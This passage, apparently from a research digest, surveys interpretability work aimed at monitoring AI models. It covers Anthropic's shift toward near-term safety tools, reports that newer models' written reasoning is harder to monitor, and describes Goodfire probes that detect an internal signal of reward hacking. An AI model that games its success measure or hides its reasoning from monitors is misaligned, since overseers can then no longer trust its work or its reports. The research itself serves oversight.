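These methods have become more important to Anthropic's interpretability team, which until recently aimed mainly to explain fully how networks work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

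Lindsey also explains that the need is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less by reading what it writes. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure practical progress (Nanda, Engels et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

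Researchers can sometimes monitor a model without translating its internal activity into text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, which is when a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Such a probe can be useful even if nobody fully understands the signal. But detecting the signal does not show that it causes reward hacking or that the model can report it, so detection alone does not justify the word "know" in the title.

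Some researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more hopeful about understanding networks directly. Many in the field had concluded that a single neuron, a basic unit of a network, often handles several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image network, for instance, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. With improvements to the network's design, but no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

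Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In a companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. This could make networks much easier to search. But a researcher looking for a concept such as force would still have to work out which neurons represent it together, and whether the network can use it beyond the predictions it was trained to make.
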